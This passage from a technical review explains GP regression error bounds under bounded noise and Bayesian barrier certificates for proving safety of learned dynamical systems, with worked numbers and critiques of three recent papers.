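For GPs, one possible link is a bound on the distance between the posterior mean m(x) and the true function f(x). Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, derive such bounds without assuming that the true function was drawn from the GP. They make two other assumptions. The noise on a measurement never exceeds a limit σ_v, and the true function has a norm of at most B in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This is a space of functions built from the kernel, and functions that vary more sharply than the kernel suggests have larger norms. Then, for every input x,

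|m(x) − f(x)| ≤ s(x) √(B² − c) + σ_v Σ |Wᵢ(x)|

Here s(x) is the posterior standard deviation, and Wᵢ(x) is the weight of measurement i in the posterior mean. The constant c is computed from the data as the smallest value of (y − u)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − u) over all noise vectors u within the limit. The first term bounds the error that would remain without noise, and the second bounds the effect of the noise.

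The GP from the first section has one measurement of 1 at x = 0 and a noise variance of 0.1. With σ_v = 0.1 and B = 2, its error is at most 0.30 × 1.81 + 0.09 = 0.64 at x = 0 and 1.80 at x = 2. Raising B to 4 roughly doubles the limit at x = 0, to 1.27. Data alone cannot confirm B, because the true function could have a sharp spike between two measurements.

When there are many measurements, their noise partly cancels. A second bound uses this to replace the noise term with

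σ_v √(2 ln(2/δ) Σ Wᵢ(x)²)

which holds with probability 1 − δ. For 100 measurements with weights of 0.01 each and δ = 0.05, the noise term falls from σ_v to 0.27σ_v.

To prove safety, Reed and colleagues combine these bounds with a barrier function, which assigns a nonnegative number to every state. The number is at most a in starting states, is at least 1 in unsafe states, and rises by at most b per step on average. The system then stays safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − (a + bN). Because the true dynamics are unknown, the condition on b must hold for every next state that the error bound allows.

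The table gives the guaranteed probability of staying safe for one step, and the time it took to find the barrier function.

| System | New bound, 95% confidence | New bound, certain | Earlier bound, certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 state variables | 0.999 (136 s) | 0.923 (147 s) | 0.499 (2,979 s) |
| Linear system, 4 state variables | 0.999 (451 s) | 0.827 (2,880 s) | 0.749 (13,233 s) |

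The differences grow with the number of steps. Over ten steps, the certain bound for the pendulum guarantees only 1 − 10 × 0.077 = 0.23, and the earlier bound guarantees nothing. The first column still gives more than 0.999.

However, the proof for that column has a gap. The probabilistic error bound holds at any single input with 95% probability, but the barrier argument requires it to hold at all states at once. Reed and colleagues take the largest bound over each region, but this does not close the gap because different noise values can cause failures at different states. One repair is to divide the 5% among 10,000 grid points, which would make the noise term 1.87 times as large, and then allow for changes between the points. The bounds in the other two columns hold at all states at once.

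The results in the table also use deep kernels, which pass the input through a neural network before applying an ordinary kernel. This makes the bounds much tighter. For a car with five state variables, the average 95% bound fell from 5.60 to 0.46, compared with a measured error of 0.06. But Reed and colleagues only argue that it is reasonable to use the same B for the deep kernel, and the guarantee fails if the true norm is larger than B.

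### Bayesian barrier certificates

Bayesian methods assume that the true system is a draw from the prior. If so, the posterior probability that a certificate is valid is also the probability that it is valid for the real system. The posterior then describes one fixed but unknown system, so the certificate must hold for the same posterior draw throughout the run.

Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, use this approach when sensors measure only part of the state. The dynamics are polynomials with unknown coefficients. A Markov chain draws sets of coefficients from the posterior, and each set defines one possible system. The method then searches for a function h that is positive inside a region and satisfies

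h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state)

for some γ between 0 and 1. Since h can shrink but cannot become negative, the system never leaves the region. To prove the inequality, a solver writes the difference between the two sides as a sum of squares, with a correction that limits the requirement to the permitted states.

In the experiment, the true system was a model of a nerve cell with two state variables and three unknown coefficients. The data were 2,000 noisy measurements of one of the variables. Lefringhausen and colleagues searched for h using 696 posterior samples and then checked it on 232 new ones. If h passes on all of them, the region is safe for the true system with probability at least 95%, at 99.9% confidence. For this guarantee, 135 new samples would be enough, because h is fixed before the check and 0.95^135 is below 0.001.

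The researchers repeated the experiment 50 times. In 36 cases h passed the check, and all 36 certificates were valid for the true system. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because if each certificate had a 5% chance of failing, all 36 would still be valid in 16% of such experiments. The samples must also be independent, which the researchers approximated by discarding 150 Markov chain samples between each pair they kept.

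Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, correct the actions of an existing controller while the system is running. They assume engineers know how the system's parts exchange and lose energy, and they use a GP to learn the formula for the stored energy from data. At each moment, a safety filter makes the smallest change to the planned action that keeps the system safe for every plausible model. If the set of plausible energy functions excludes 5% of the posterior probability and the set of plausible motions excludes another 5%, the system stays safe for all time with posterior probability at least 90%.

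In simulations of a mass on a spring, violations became more common as the allowed failure probability increased, and rarer as training data was added. The observed and predicted rates agreed less closely for small failure probabilities, which matter most for safety, than for large ones.

Their suggested size for the set of plausible motions is also too small for systems with more than two state variables. They use an ellipsoid with squared radius 2 ln(1/η), where η is the permitted failure probability. At a single state, this is exact for two variables, such as the position and momentum of the mass. Their second example, a robot arm with two joints, has four state variables. With η = 0.05, the squared radius is 5.99, and the ellipsoid contains only 80% of the posterior. It would need a squared radius of 9.49 to contain 95% at a single state, and a larger one to do so at all states at once.
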